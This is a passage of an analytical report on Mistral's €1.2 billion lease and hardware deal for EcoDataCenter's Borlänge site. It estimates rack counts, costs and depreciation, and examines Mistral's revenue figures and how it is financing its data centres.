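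Finland has not gone so far, but its grid operator, Fingrid (2025), expects a shortage of connection capacity in the south and is restricting new energy storage there until 2029 to leave room for other users.

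## What €1.2 billion buys: the lease, the chips and the cost per megawatt

With grid connections this scarce, a hall that already has power is the most valuable thing EcoDataCenter can offer a tenant. Mistral then has to fill its part of the hall with machines that probably cost two to three times as much as the building around them. Published prices for racks and buildings help narrow down how the €1.2 billion divides between the two. Dollar figures below use the announcement-day rate of $1.19 to the euro.

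### Who pays for what

A colocation operator recovers what it spends on land, the building, and power and cooling equipment through rent. The tenant usually pays a monthly price for each kilowatt it reserves, used or not, and normally pays for electricity separately. The tenant also buys the GPUs, the network that links them and the storage, and bears the risk that the machines go out of date.

The known facts about Borlänge fit this pattern. Baxtel lists EcoDataCenter as the building's owner and gives the site's capacity as IT load, which suggests that Mensch's 23 MW is IT load too. EcoDataCenter also has its own construction funding. It borrowed €600 million from Deutsche Bank's private credit and infrastructure business, mainly for Falun and Borlänge, according to RCR Wireless' *EcoDataCenter secures fresh funds to fuel Swedish expansion*. With that loan, EcoDataCenter and its owner Areim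 had raised about €1.8 billion since 2023.

Only a few of EcoDataCenter's costs are public. The first plot of land cost SEK 400 million (about €36 million), which would be only 3 per cent of the €1.2 billion even if EcoDataCenter charged Mistral for all of it. Bravida's electrical work on the first two buildings comes to less than €1 million per megawatt, but that probably excludes expensive equipment such as generators and transformers.

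The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation at $5.9 million, made up of $3.4 million for the computers and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, has published a newer estimate for Vera Rubin. It expects a 1 GW data centre to cost up to $47 billion and hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks come to $32 billion, or 69 per cent of the total, compared with 58 per cent for the computers in Bernstein's estimate.

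The remainder, which covers the building, power and cooling, is nearly $15 million per megawatt in both cases. At that price, the infrastructure for 23 MW would cost about €285 million. This estimate uses international averages, and EcoDataCenter's actual costs could differ substantially.

### The cost per megawatt

Dividing €1.2 billion by 23 MW gives about €52 million per megawatt. Published figures for whole AI data centres, including the machines, are mostly a little lower. Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia gave $50–60 billion on an earnings call. Mensch has put it at roughly $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*.

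The closest European comparison is in Jämsä, Finland, where the French company Sesterce plans a liquid-cooled 200 MW AI data centre for €10 billion. Like Kvarnsveden, the site is a paper mill that closed in 2021. Daily Baltic's *French firm plans 10 billion euro AI data centre in Finland* (2026) reports that Sesterce has made its investment decision and signed a customer, but has named neither the customer nor the funders. The town's mayor was still waiting for permits. Sesterce has not published a breakdown of the planned €10 billion either.

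| Project or estimate | Total | Per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Borlänge, Mistral's share | €1.2 billion for 23 MW | €52 million |
| Jämsä, Sesterce | €10 billion for 200 MW | €50 million |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion for 1 GW | €42–50 million |
| Mensch | $50 billion for 1 GW | €42 million |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion for 1 GW | €39 million |
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion for 1 GW | €29 million |
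| Mistral's plan for 2027 | €4 billion for 200 MW | €20 million |

Borlänge is at the top of the table, though part of the difference may come from how megawatts are counted. The per-gigawatt figures probably refer to whole-site power. If Mistral's 23 MW is IT load, cooling and other overheads would bring its share of the site to about 26 MW, and the cost would fall to €45 million per megawatt.

Mistral's own plan implies a much lower cost per megawatt than the other figures. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* describes a €4 billion programme across France and Sweden, with capacity growing toward 200 MW by 2027. If the programme includes Borlänge, €2.8 billion is left for the other 177 MW, or about €16 million per megawatt. Foxconn's figures imply about €27 million per megawatt for Vera Rubin racks alone. At Mensch's figure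 of $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 MW would cost about €8.4 billion, more than twice the programme's budget.

The €4 billion therefore almost certainly excludes some costs. It may cover only Mistral's upfront spending, without future rent or hardware that partners pay for, whereas the Swedish figure may include years of rent.

Older chips also bring down the French costs. Mistral took out its $830 million loan to buy 13,800 GB300 GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin, according to TahawulTech's *Mistral AI plans to build 200MW of data centre compute capacity*. That is about $60,000 per GPU, or $4.3 million for a rack of 72. A Vera Rubin rack costs about twice as much but draws more power, so the difference per megawatt is smaller.

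Mistral may also be counting capacity generously in France. Linklaters says the deal brought the company's powered capacity to 44 MW. The 13,800 GPUs would fill about 192 racks, which would draw about 23 MW at 120 kW each, RISE's figure for a rack of that period. The other 21 MW must be for cooling, other machines or future expansion. If Mistral counts capacity the same way in the 200 MW target, the plan's €20 million per megawatt would be closer to €40 million per megawatt of GPU load.

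A less likely explanation is that the €1.2 billion pays for more than 23 MW. *European AI Autonomy*, from heise online, reports that the site will "initially" provide 23 MW. €1.2 billion would buy 60 MW at €20 million per megawatt, but Mistral has not announced a second phase at Borlänge.

### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

Mistral has not specified which Vera Rubin machines it will install. The standard choice for a large cluster is the NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed the GPUs data. Fast links connect all 72 GPUs so that software can treat them almost as one machine. According to Nvidia, the GPUs in a rack have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes about half a terabyte, so a rack can hold a very large model and still have plenty of memory for users' conversations.

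A rack runs faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, because it has less data to move and simpler arithmetic to do. Using fewer bits also introduces rounding errors that developers have to keep under control. Nvidia gives the following peak speeds in petaflops, or million billion calculations per second.

| Number format | Bits | Petaflops per rack |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, inference | 4 | 3,600 |
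| NVFP4, training | 4 | 2,520 |
| FP8 and FP6, training | 8 or 6 | 1,260 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 16 | 288 |
| TF32 | 19 | 144 |
| FP32 | 32 | 9.4 |
| FP64 | 64 | 2.4 |

The highest figure is the least realistic, because it holds only if many of the numbers in a model are zeros that the chip can skip. The training figures do not depend on this. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes training almost nine times as fast, which shows how heavily Nvidia designed the chip around low precision. Mistral will get full value from its racks only if it trains and runs its models in low-precision formats. FP64, which many scientific simulations need, is more than a thousand times slower than NVFP4.

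Nvidia's specifications do not include the power draw of a rack. Estimates for a single GPU range from 1.8 kilowatts in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, a reported figure that could rise, to 2.3 kilowatts in CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. A rack's 72 GPUs would then need between 130 and 166 kilowatts, before counting CPUs, switches and losses. In Gigabyte's rack specification, *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the metal bar that distributes electricity inside the rack can carry 5,000 amps at 54 volts, which gives an upper limit of 270 kilowatts. About 200 kilowatts per rack is a reasonable working estimate.

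Liquid cooling removes all of that heat. The rack accepts water at up to 45°C, which is warm enough that Nvidia recommends outdoor-air coolers like those planned for the roofs at Borlänge. EcoDataCenter has also planned chillers for the campus, perhaps because other tenants will bring machines that need colder water. Capacitors in the rack smooth out the sudden swings in power when thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together.

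Supply should not hold up a 2027 opening. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the NVL72 had shipped, more than six months before Bravida expects to finish the electrical work at Borlänge. The Vera Rubin platform generated $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Even at about $8 million per rack, that is enough for about 2,500 racks, and Mistral needs around a hundred.

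### How many racks fit in 23 MW

The answer depends mainly on how close to the limit an operator runs its power supply. The three estimates below rest on different assumptions.

At Foxconn's density of 3,557 racks per gigawatt, each rack takes up 281 kilowatts of the site's power, including cooling and reserves. If 23 MW is the whole site's power, it supports about 82 racks.

If 23 MW is the IT load, and storage and the network between racks use a tenth of it, the remaining 20.7 MW supports about 103 racks at 200 kW each.

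Nvidia advertises 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW data centre, or 180 kW per rack including all overheads. At that density, 23 MW supports about 128 racks.

Nvidia's number relies on its power-management software. Operators normally reserve enough electricity for every rack to run at full power at once, which rarely happens. The software shifts power to the racks that need it and limits the others, so the same supply can support 30 per cent more equipment, according to an interview in SiliconANGLE (2026). Without that gain, Nvidia's density would give about 7,100 GPUs, close to the middle estimate.

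Prices are also uncertain because Nvidia does not publish them. In the spring, Tom's Hardware cited quotes of $5–7 million per rack, some without a proper warranty. Later estimates are higher. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Morgan Stanley put the price to the largest cloud companies at about $7.8 million. The GPUs, at $55,000 each, account for about $4 million of that, and memory for another $2 million. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein expects $9.1 million because of rising memory prices.

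The higher price is the better estimate for Borlänge. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, when Mistral will need its racks. Adding 15 per cent to Morgan Stanley's figure gives almost exactly $9 million. Mistral is also a much smaller buyer than the companies behind these estimates, which may weaken its bargaining position, although Nvidia is a shareholder and may offer it good terms.

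| Assumption (all figures are estimates) | Racks | GPUs | At $7.8 million per rack | At $9.1 million per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's density | 82 | 5,900 | €540 million | €630 million |
| 200-kilowatt rack | 103 | 7,400 | €680 million | €790 million |
| Nvidia's density | 128 | 9,200 | €840 million | €980 million |

For comparison, Nvidia's customer Noetra is planning a Japanese national AI facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, nearly four times the middle estimate.

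### Three readings of the €1.2 billion

The rack prices include the links inside each rack and some storage. Mistral also needs a network between the racks and shared storage for training data. An allowance of 10 per cent for these brings the middle estimate to between €740 million and €870 million.

It would be hard to spend €1.2 billion on hardware alone with 23 MW of capacity. At Nvidia's density and the higher rack price, the hardware would cost just under €1.1 billion, including network and storage. To reach €1.2 billion, Mistral would have to pay even more per rack or be counting a later upgrade.

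The €1.2 billion fits hardware plus rent much better. Suppose EcoDataCenter spends €285 million on Mistral's share of the buildings and wants to recover it over 15 years with a 9 per cent return. The rent would be about €35 million a year, or €128 per kilowatt per month. Electricity would add the €16 million a year calculated earlier. After paying for hardware at the middle estimate, Mistral could cover six to nine years of rent and electricity, which is a plausible length for a lease.

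The €1.2 billion could also be the two companies' combined spending. The same hardware plus €285 million for the buildings comes to between €1.03 billion and €1.15 billion, and somewhat more expensive buildings would make up the difference.

The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between these last two readings. The press release slightly favours the joint total, because EcoDataCenter and Mistral announced the sum together. But Reuters and Tech.eu both attributed it to Mistral, and "long-term" suits a lease better than a purchase. Hardware plus rent is probably the right reading, though the evidence for it is only slightly stronger. Either way, Mistral's largest bill, for the racks, is likely to be well under €1 billion and due around the time they arrive.

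### Depreciation and the cost of a late opening

Depreciation is the loss of an asset's value as it ages, which accountants spread over its expected useful life. A building can last for decades, but large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and chips can become less competitive sooner. Nvidia now releases a major improvement roughly every year, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server manufacturer 2CRSi.

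The mismatch affects how developers design data centres. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Built Around Nvidia Vera Rubin Specs*, describes a project in Mikkeli, Finland, whose designers separated the building's systems from the computers so that the owner can replace the chips more cheaply. Hart compares a building life of 10 to 15 years with GPU "refresh cycles" of one to two years, but the shorter figure describes how often new chips appear, and few owners replace working machines that quickly.

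Old GPUs keep running, but they earn less when newer ones do the same work for less money. Nvidia cites a test by CoreWeave in which Vera Rubin handled ten times as much work per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell racks that went on sale about two years earlier. Typical gains may be smaller, because the test covered one model and Nvidia, which sells the chips, chose to publicise the result. Still, in a hall limited to 23 MW, every old rack uses power that a newer one could turn into more revenue, so Mistral may want to replace its racks before they wear out.

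Nvidia's next generation, Rubin Ultra, is due in the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. If Borlänge opens in the second half of 2027, its machines will be Nvidia's newest for about a year. The halls could also become outdated, because the industry is moving toward 800-volt power distribution and racks that draw up to a megawatt. EcoDataCenter might have to rebuild part of the electrical and cooling systems before such racks could replace Mistral's.

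The current shortage, by contrast, helps used GPUs hold their value better, because customers keep renting older systems when new ones are scarce and rising in price. The five-year assumption may prove cautious if the shortage lasts until 2030, but too generous if supply catches up.

The €870 million of hardware, written off evenly over five years, loses about €14 million in value every month. The €285 million of buildings, written off over 25 years, loses less than €1 million a month. With rent and electricity added, this implies that each GPU must earn roughly €3.50 for every hour of the year to cover costs, excluding interest and staff. If customers or Mistral's own researchers use the machines only 70 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about €5 per hour of use.

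A delay is therefore most expensive if the racks have already arrived. Six months in storage would cost Mistral about €87 million in depreciation. It can avoid most of that loss by taking delivery only when the halls are ready, but its revenue would still be delayed. It would also have less time to sell access to the racks before Rubin Ultra arrives, and an opening in early 2028 could leave it about six months.

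## Mistral's revenue: from $20 million to over $400 million a year

By the estimates above, depreciation, rent and electricity at Borlänge will cost Mistral about €225 million ($270 million) a year, whether or not anyone uses the machines. On the day of the announcement, Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised revenue run rate was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier. This one 23 MW site would therefore take about two-thirds of Mistral's revenue at that rate. The Decoder reported that Mensch was aiming for $1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

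### How a run rate works

According to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, Mensch's run rate is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve. A run rate of $400 million therefore corresponds to sales of about $33 million in January 2026, and the earlier figure of $20 million to less than $1.7 million in January 2025.

The method suits a fast-growing company, whose sales over the past year understate its current size, but it assumes the month was typical. If $5 million of the January 2026 sales came from one-off projects, those projects added $60 million to the run rate. When sales are small, a single invoice can also change the growth rate. An extra $500,000 in January 2025 would have raised that month's run rate to $26 million, and Mensch would have reported fifteenfold growth instead of twentyfold.

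Mistral's booked revenue, the amount it actually earned over 2025, was $200 million, according to Forbes' *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026). That was half the run rate of January 2026 because sales were so low at the start of 2025.

Contracted revenue is the total value of signed agreements, including work the company will do in later years. A five-year contract worth $100 million adds only $20 million to annual revenue. The distinction matters for Mistral because most of its customers have "very large strategic" deals lasting several years, its chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, told Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*).

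Mistral was not yet profitable in April 2026, which Forbes attributed to the high cost of computing and data.

### Checking the growth

In March 2025, Mensch had already told Fortune (2025) that revenue had risen 25-fold in a year, but he would not disclose the starting or current figure. If the run rate was still about $20 million that month, twelve months earlier it was about $800,000, an amount a few small contracts could produce.

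Later in 2025, the Financial Times reported that Mistral had probably passed $100 million in annual sales and had recently signed contracts worth several hundred million dollars. According to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, Mensch said revenue had tripled since early 2025. These figures do not fit the $20 million starting point, which would have tripled to only $60 million. To reach $100 million by tripling, revenue would have had to start at about $33 million, and $400 million is twelve times that. The newspaper may have counted sales differently, or Mistral may have had an unusually weak January.

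By September 2025, Mistral was reporting €300 million (about $350 million) in annual recurring revenue (ARR), according to Maddyness. ARR is similar to a run rate but normally leaves out one-off work. Some companies also include contracts that customers have signed but not started paying for.

| Period | Amount | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | well short of $50 million | revenue for the year | Forbes |
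| January 2025 | $20 million | run rate | Mensch |
| Mid-2025 | probably over $100 million | annual sales | Financial Times |
| September 2025 | €300 million | ARR | Maddyness |
| 2025 | $200 million | revenue for the year | Forbes |
| January 2026 | over $400 million | run rate | Mensch |

Most of the growth seems to have come in the summer of 2025, probably as some of the large new contracts began to bring in money. From September to January, revenue rose by only about 15 per cent, if the two measures are comparable.

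As a rough check, interpolating linearly between the annualised figures, with the $100 million placed in June, gives revenue of about $190 million for 2025, close to the $200 million in Forbes. But Forbes gives no source for its number, which may also have come from Mistral, and none of the figures comes from audited accounts. A run rate of around $400 million is credible, though the twentyfold multiple is less reliable because it depends on a single month of very low revenue.

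### Two targets for 2026

Mensch set two revenue targets a few weeks apart, and press reports often merge them. Telecomlive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) reports that he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that Mistral should exceed €1 billion in revenue in 2026. In February he told the Financial Times that annual recurring revenue would reach $1 billion by the end of the year. The euro target counts sales over the whole year, while the dollar target annualises recurring revenue at its December rate.

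If monthly sales rose in a straight line from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, Mistral would end the year with a run rate of $1 billion and meet the dollar target. Its revenue for the whole year, however, would be only about $700 million, or €590 million. To meet the Davos target of €1 billion in revenue with the same start and steady growth, it would need to sell about $165 million in December. That is a run rate of nearly $2 billion, about twice the dollar target.

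Mistral repeated the €1 billion revenue target at a Paris event in May, according to VentureBeat. In April, Mensch had told Forbes that he expected around $80 million a month by December. That is a run rate of $960 million a year, just below the $1 billion target and far below the €1 billion one. In Davos, he may have been using "revenue" loosely to mean run rate. The two are easily confused, as in Nolan's article, which says Mistral is on track for more than $1 billion "in revenue by the end of the year".

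In the latest public statement, on 8 September 2026, Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the company was on track for $1 billion in ARR by year-end. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft) does not give a current figure, so February's is still the latest actual number.

To get from $400 million to $1 billion, Mistral would have to grow by almost 9 per cent a month from January to December. Between September 2025 and January 2026 it grew by only about 3.5 per cent a month, which would have brought it to less than $600 million. If Bergqvist, who had eight months of sales to judge from, is right, growth must have sped up considerably. Mistral can probably reach the dollar target, though it could miss it narrowly. It will almost certainly miss the euro target unless it books some very large sales in the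 last months of the year. The Borlänge data centre can't contribute to either target because it opens in 2027.

### Where the money comes from

Mistral does not publish a breakdown of its revenue, but its main sources of income are known.

Mistral's largest source of revenue is probably licences and support for models that customers run on their own servers. Mistral turned to this business after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheaper and more capable open models, according to Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. The buyers include banks, industrial groups and governments that want to keep sensitive data in-house. *Mistral*, a TIME profile by Ostrovsky (2026), reports that the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure.

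Customers can download many of Mistral's models for free, but large organisations need more than a model. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) lists the other tasks: connecting databases, managing who may see what, monitoring the answers and guaranteeing that the service stays up. Mistral sells tools for these tasks and access to models it does not give away.

Mistral also does *custom work*, sending engineers to work inside a customer's organisation, an approach it borrowed from the American data company Palantir. At HSBC they are building tools to help the bank's 200,000 employees with repetitive tasks such as compliance checks. Mistral bought the Austrian startup Emmi AI in May 2026 to support industrial projects, including deals with Airbus and BMW. Custom work ties customers to Mistral, but it is harder to expand than software sales because each project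 needs skilled people. In the summer of 2026, about a third of Mistral's 168 open positions were in selling to and working with large companies, according to the hiring tracker Zeki Data, cited by Nolan.

*API use* brings in money each time a customer's software sends a request to a model on servers that Mistral owns or rents. An API is the connection between the two programs, and Sacra reports that Mistral charges for it by usage.

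*Chat subscriptions* from companies and individuals also bring in revenue. Individuals probably contribute little, since even 100,000 subscribers at $14 a month, the price Asplund gives for the Pro plan, would pay only about $17 million a year.

*Rented computing* is Mistral's newest business and the most relevant to Borlänge. It contributed little or nothing to the run rate Mensch announced in February, a month before Mistral Compute took on its first external customers.

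Europe accounts for 60 per cent of revenue, or roughly $240 million a year at the February run rate. The other 40 per cent comes from the United States and the rest of the world. Bergqvist said in September that the customer base was growing particularly in Asia and North America.

Mistral depends on a small number of large accounts. If 100 companies had provided all of its revenue in February, each would have paid an average of $4 million a year. By September it had more than 125 customers, and annual revenue of $1 billion would require an average of about $8 million from each. Most of the growth must therefore come from existing customers spending more or from a few very large new contracts, and losing a large customer would noticeably reduce revenue.

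### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Mistral is still tiny beside its two largest American rivals.

| | Revenue in 2025 | Annualised revenue, early 2026 | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion (November) |
| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | $14 billion | $47 billion (August, estimate) |
| Mistral | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1 billion (year-end target) |

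The 2025 revenues come from Forbes and the early-2026 figures from Asplund, whose OpenAI number dates from 2025. The latest Anthropic figure is an estimate from Nolan's article and is probably out of date. The latest OpenAI figure comes from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

At the start of the year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 50 times Mistral's, and Anthropic's was 35 times Mistral's. If Mistral meets its target, OpenAI's revenue will still be about 50 times as large, while Anthropic's will be at least 47 times as large.

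These ratios are approximate because the companies calculate annualised revenue differently. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore. Its annualised revenue rose 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, but then stayed flat for two months, and at the end of November it was 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. Despite its higher revenue, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter.

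Forbes also cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of 500 executives at American companies. It put Anthropic's market share at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Mistral's at 2. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and the survey does not cover the region where Mistral earns most of its money. But the results do suggest that Mistral still has very few customers in the largest market for AI.

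### What the revenue shows about demand for Borlänge

Mistral's growth shows that companies will pay for its models and engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that they will pay to use its computers in Sweden. Sales reached $400 million a year before Mistral Compute had any external customers, and in August most customers still ran the models on their own machines or in cloud services they had chosen. For example, a bank that renews a licence to run Mistral's models on its own servers adds to Mistral's revenue without using the GPUs at Borlänge.

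Mistral could move some of its existing work, such as handling API requests and chat conversations, to Borlänge. The Decoder noted in February that some of Mistral's services still ran on the servers of large American cloud companies. Moving them would save Mistral the rent it pays those companies, so the site could be useful even without new customers. Mistral's researchers will also need GPUs to train models, although training brings in money only later, if the models sell. Mistral has not disclosed how much computing it uses for its services or for training.

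Where Mistral's customers are also matters, because Mensch plans to train models at night. Customers in Asia and North America would need the machines during some of those hours, which would bring in more revenue but leave less time for research.

If Mistral's annualised revenue reaches $1 billion, the estimated cost of Borlänge would fall from two-thirds of revenue to about a quarter. That would be much easier to cover, but still a large expense for a company that has other data centres to pay for and was unprofitable in April. Orders for computing are better evidence of demand for it than total revenue is. The largest known order is from Microsoft, which agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Landauro and Howcroft.

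## How Mistral is paying for Borlänge and its other data centres

Mistral has to buy the machines up front, but an order like Microsoft's usually brings in money only once they are running. For Borlänge, the racks, network and storage will probably cost between €740 million and €870 million, most of it due around delivery in 2027. Mistral's sales in February were running at about €336 million a year. The upper estimate equals more than two and a half years of sales at that rate, before Mistral pays for staff or its French data centres. Even if Mistral reached its target of $1 billion a year, the hardware would take a full year's revenue.

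Outside money has to fill the gap. Mistral announced five deals between September 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | Deal | What the other side gets | Main risk to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion from investors led by ASML | About 14 per cent of the company | Shares lose value |
| March 2026 | $830 million loan from seven banks | Interest and repayment | GPUs earn too little to repay the loan |
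| July 2026 | Microsoft's "multibillion dollar" commitment | Use of Mistral's GPUs in Europe | Capacity arrives late |
| August 2026 | European Compute Units for five buyers | Computing capacity for about five years | Late delivery, or a fall in market prices |
| September 2026 | €3 billion from investors led by Samsung | About 14 per cent of the company | Shares lose value |

The share sales and the loan total about €5.4 billion. The value of the other two deals is not public, nor is the amount, if any, that the customers pay in advance.

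### Selling shares

Mistral never has to repay the money that investors pay for new shares. If the company fails, shareholders are paid last, after banks and suppliers. Mistral can also spend this money on research and salaries, which banks rarely finance. But existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company.

ASML provided €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in 2025 and received a stake of about 11 per cent. The 2025 round was the only one of the five funding deals that Mistral had completed when it committed to Borlänge in February 2026.

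Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chipmaker, led the 2026 round, with PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The European Commission set up the fund so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* puts the fund's size at roughly €5 billion. The new shareholders also include BlackRock funds and the state of Luxembourg, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), while ASML and the French public investment bank Bpifrance invested again.

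Euronews (2026) reported that Mistral's valuation had almost doubled in a year, but existing shareholders gained less. The €21 billion valuation includes the €3 billion of new cash, so investors valued the existing shares at about €18 billion, 54 per cent more than the €11.7 billion valuation of September 2025.

Mistral's executives have stressed different uses for the new money. Mensch talked about data centres and computing capacity, while Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the money would power Mistral's models and pay for frontier research. *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure* (Uffindell, 2026) reports that the company's announcement covers both, along with international expansion. None of these accounts gives a breakdown. A third of the round would buy all the machines for Borlänge.

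### The $830 million loan

The March 2026 loan was Mistral's first debt financing, according to Quartz. It pays for only the French site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The law firms on the deal, Linklaters for the banks and Gide for Mistral, name no other location. The hardware also suggests this, since the loan is for 13,800 GB300 GPUs and Borlänge is to have the newer Vera Rubin. Some accounts say the loan also covers the Swedish data centre, probably because news reports on it mentioned that project as background.

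Linklaters describes the loan as "limited recourse" and as the first of its kind for GPUs in Europe. Limited recourse means that the banks rely mainly on the GPUs and the income from them for repayment, and have only restricted claims on the rest of the company. In an ordinary company loan, they could claim repayment from everything the borrower owns. If the French cluster earned too little, the banks would bear part of the loss, and they probably couldn't claim most of Mistral's other assets, including its machines at Borlänge.

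The loan has two parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. Mistral probably needs the dollars for Nvidia's hardware and the euros for local costs. Laurent (2026) notes in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that the terms are undisclosed. As an illustration, repaying the full $830 million over five years at 8 per cent interest would cost about $208 million a year, half of Mistral's February run rate. Each of the 13,800 GPUs would have to earn about $1.70 for every hour of the year to cover the repayments.

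Revenue from Nvidia may give the banks some protection. Gide says Mistral will make capacity at the site available to Nvidia, but doesn't give the amount or the price. If Nvidia pays for it under a long contract, part of the income for repaying the loan would come from one of the world's richest companies. Nvidia would then be a supplier, a shareholder and a customer of the same project.

### Fluidstack's exit and the opening date

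The data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel is the best evidence of whether Mistral can deliver one on time. In March 2025 Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, announced that it would deliver Europe's largest AI supercomputer to Mistral that year. The French developer Eclairion was to provide the data centre. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) describes a planned 40 MW facility with 18,000 GPUs, to be installed in phases.

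A year later Fluidstack had left. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 18 March, says the company had also dropped a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel in northern France. Fluidstack was turning to the United States, where it had a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic, about 60 times the size of Mistral's loan.

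The exit seems to have done little damage. Seven banks agreed to the loan within two weeks of Bloomberg's report, and some of the machines were already working. Mistral may also have taken over much of the work early on, since it says its own procurement began in April 2025, a month after Fluidstack's announcement. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, spoke at a conference in May 2026 about "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get full speed out of the hardware.

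Mistral still missed the original promise of delivery in 2025. The first racks, with GB200 GPUs, arrived in July 2025 but did not serve production work until February 2026, at least a month or two late. The delay is longer if the original plan meant all 18,000 GPUs.

It is less clear whether the GB300 cluster started on time. The first of these GPUs arrived in December 2025, and Linklaters expected the facility to be operational in the second quarter of 2026. Around the VivaTech trade fair that June, Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" the 44 MW data centre, though its first deployment was already running. Mistral now lists GB300s among the GPUs it offers, so at least some of them are probably in service. But its published timeline ends in March and has no entry for them, so they may have started late.

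This is a fairly good record for a company that had never run a data centre and lost a main contractor. It is only partly a guide to Borlänge, where EcoDataCenter is responsible for the building and has more experience than Mistral. Mistral's job there is to install and tune the machines, which took it about seven months with the first racks in France. Its engineers may work faster on newer racks now that they have done it once, but if they take a similar time from mid-2027, Borlänge would reach full production in early 2028.

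### What Microsoft is buying

Mistral gained a much larger customer for its GPUs in July 2026, when Microsoft made a "multibillion dollar commitment" to use part of Mistral's European capacity to develop AI and run Microsoft's cloud services. The companies announced the deal in a joint press release (Microsoft, 2026) but did not disclose its exact value or the amount of computing power, according to AFP's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026).

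Microsoft is a customer in this agreement. Its president, Brad Smith, told Dastin of Reuters that the deal included no new stake in Mistral, and Microsoft did not take part in the September share sale. It is already a small shareholder, having invested about $16 million in 2024. Some reports made the new deal sound like an investment. The Stack wrote that Microsoft would "invest billions" in new capacity, and Reuters headlined Dastin's report *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

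If Microsoft pays in advance, Mistral can use the money to buy GPUs. If Microsoft pays only as it uses them, Mistral has to finance the hardware itself, though it can use the contract to support a loan application. Either way, Mistral carries most of the construction risk, because a customer of Microsoft's size can normally insist on compensation or the right to cancel if capacity arrives late.

Reports also differ on whether the agreement includes Borlänge. Dastin writes that Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to use Mistral's data centres in France, and one industry directory names Sweden as well. The press release says only "Europe-based", and The Stack refers to Mistral's data centres across Europe.

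The hardware is the best argument for including Borlänge. According to the release, Mistral's new capacity will use "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs, and Borlänge, which should hold about 7,400, is the only site where Mistral has publicly announced them. But Mistral could also put Vera Rubin racks in France, especially as it has not yet named sites for most of its planned capacity.

Data Center Map's *EcoDataCenter Borlänge* lists Mistral as the site's only tenant, but this is weak evidence against Microsoft's involvement. Microsoft would rent GPUs from Mistral, not space from EcoDataCenter, so it probably wouldn't appear in a list of tenants.

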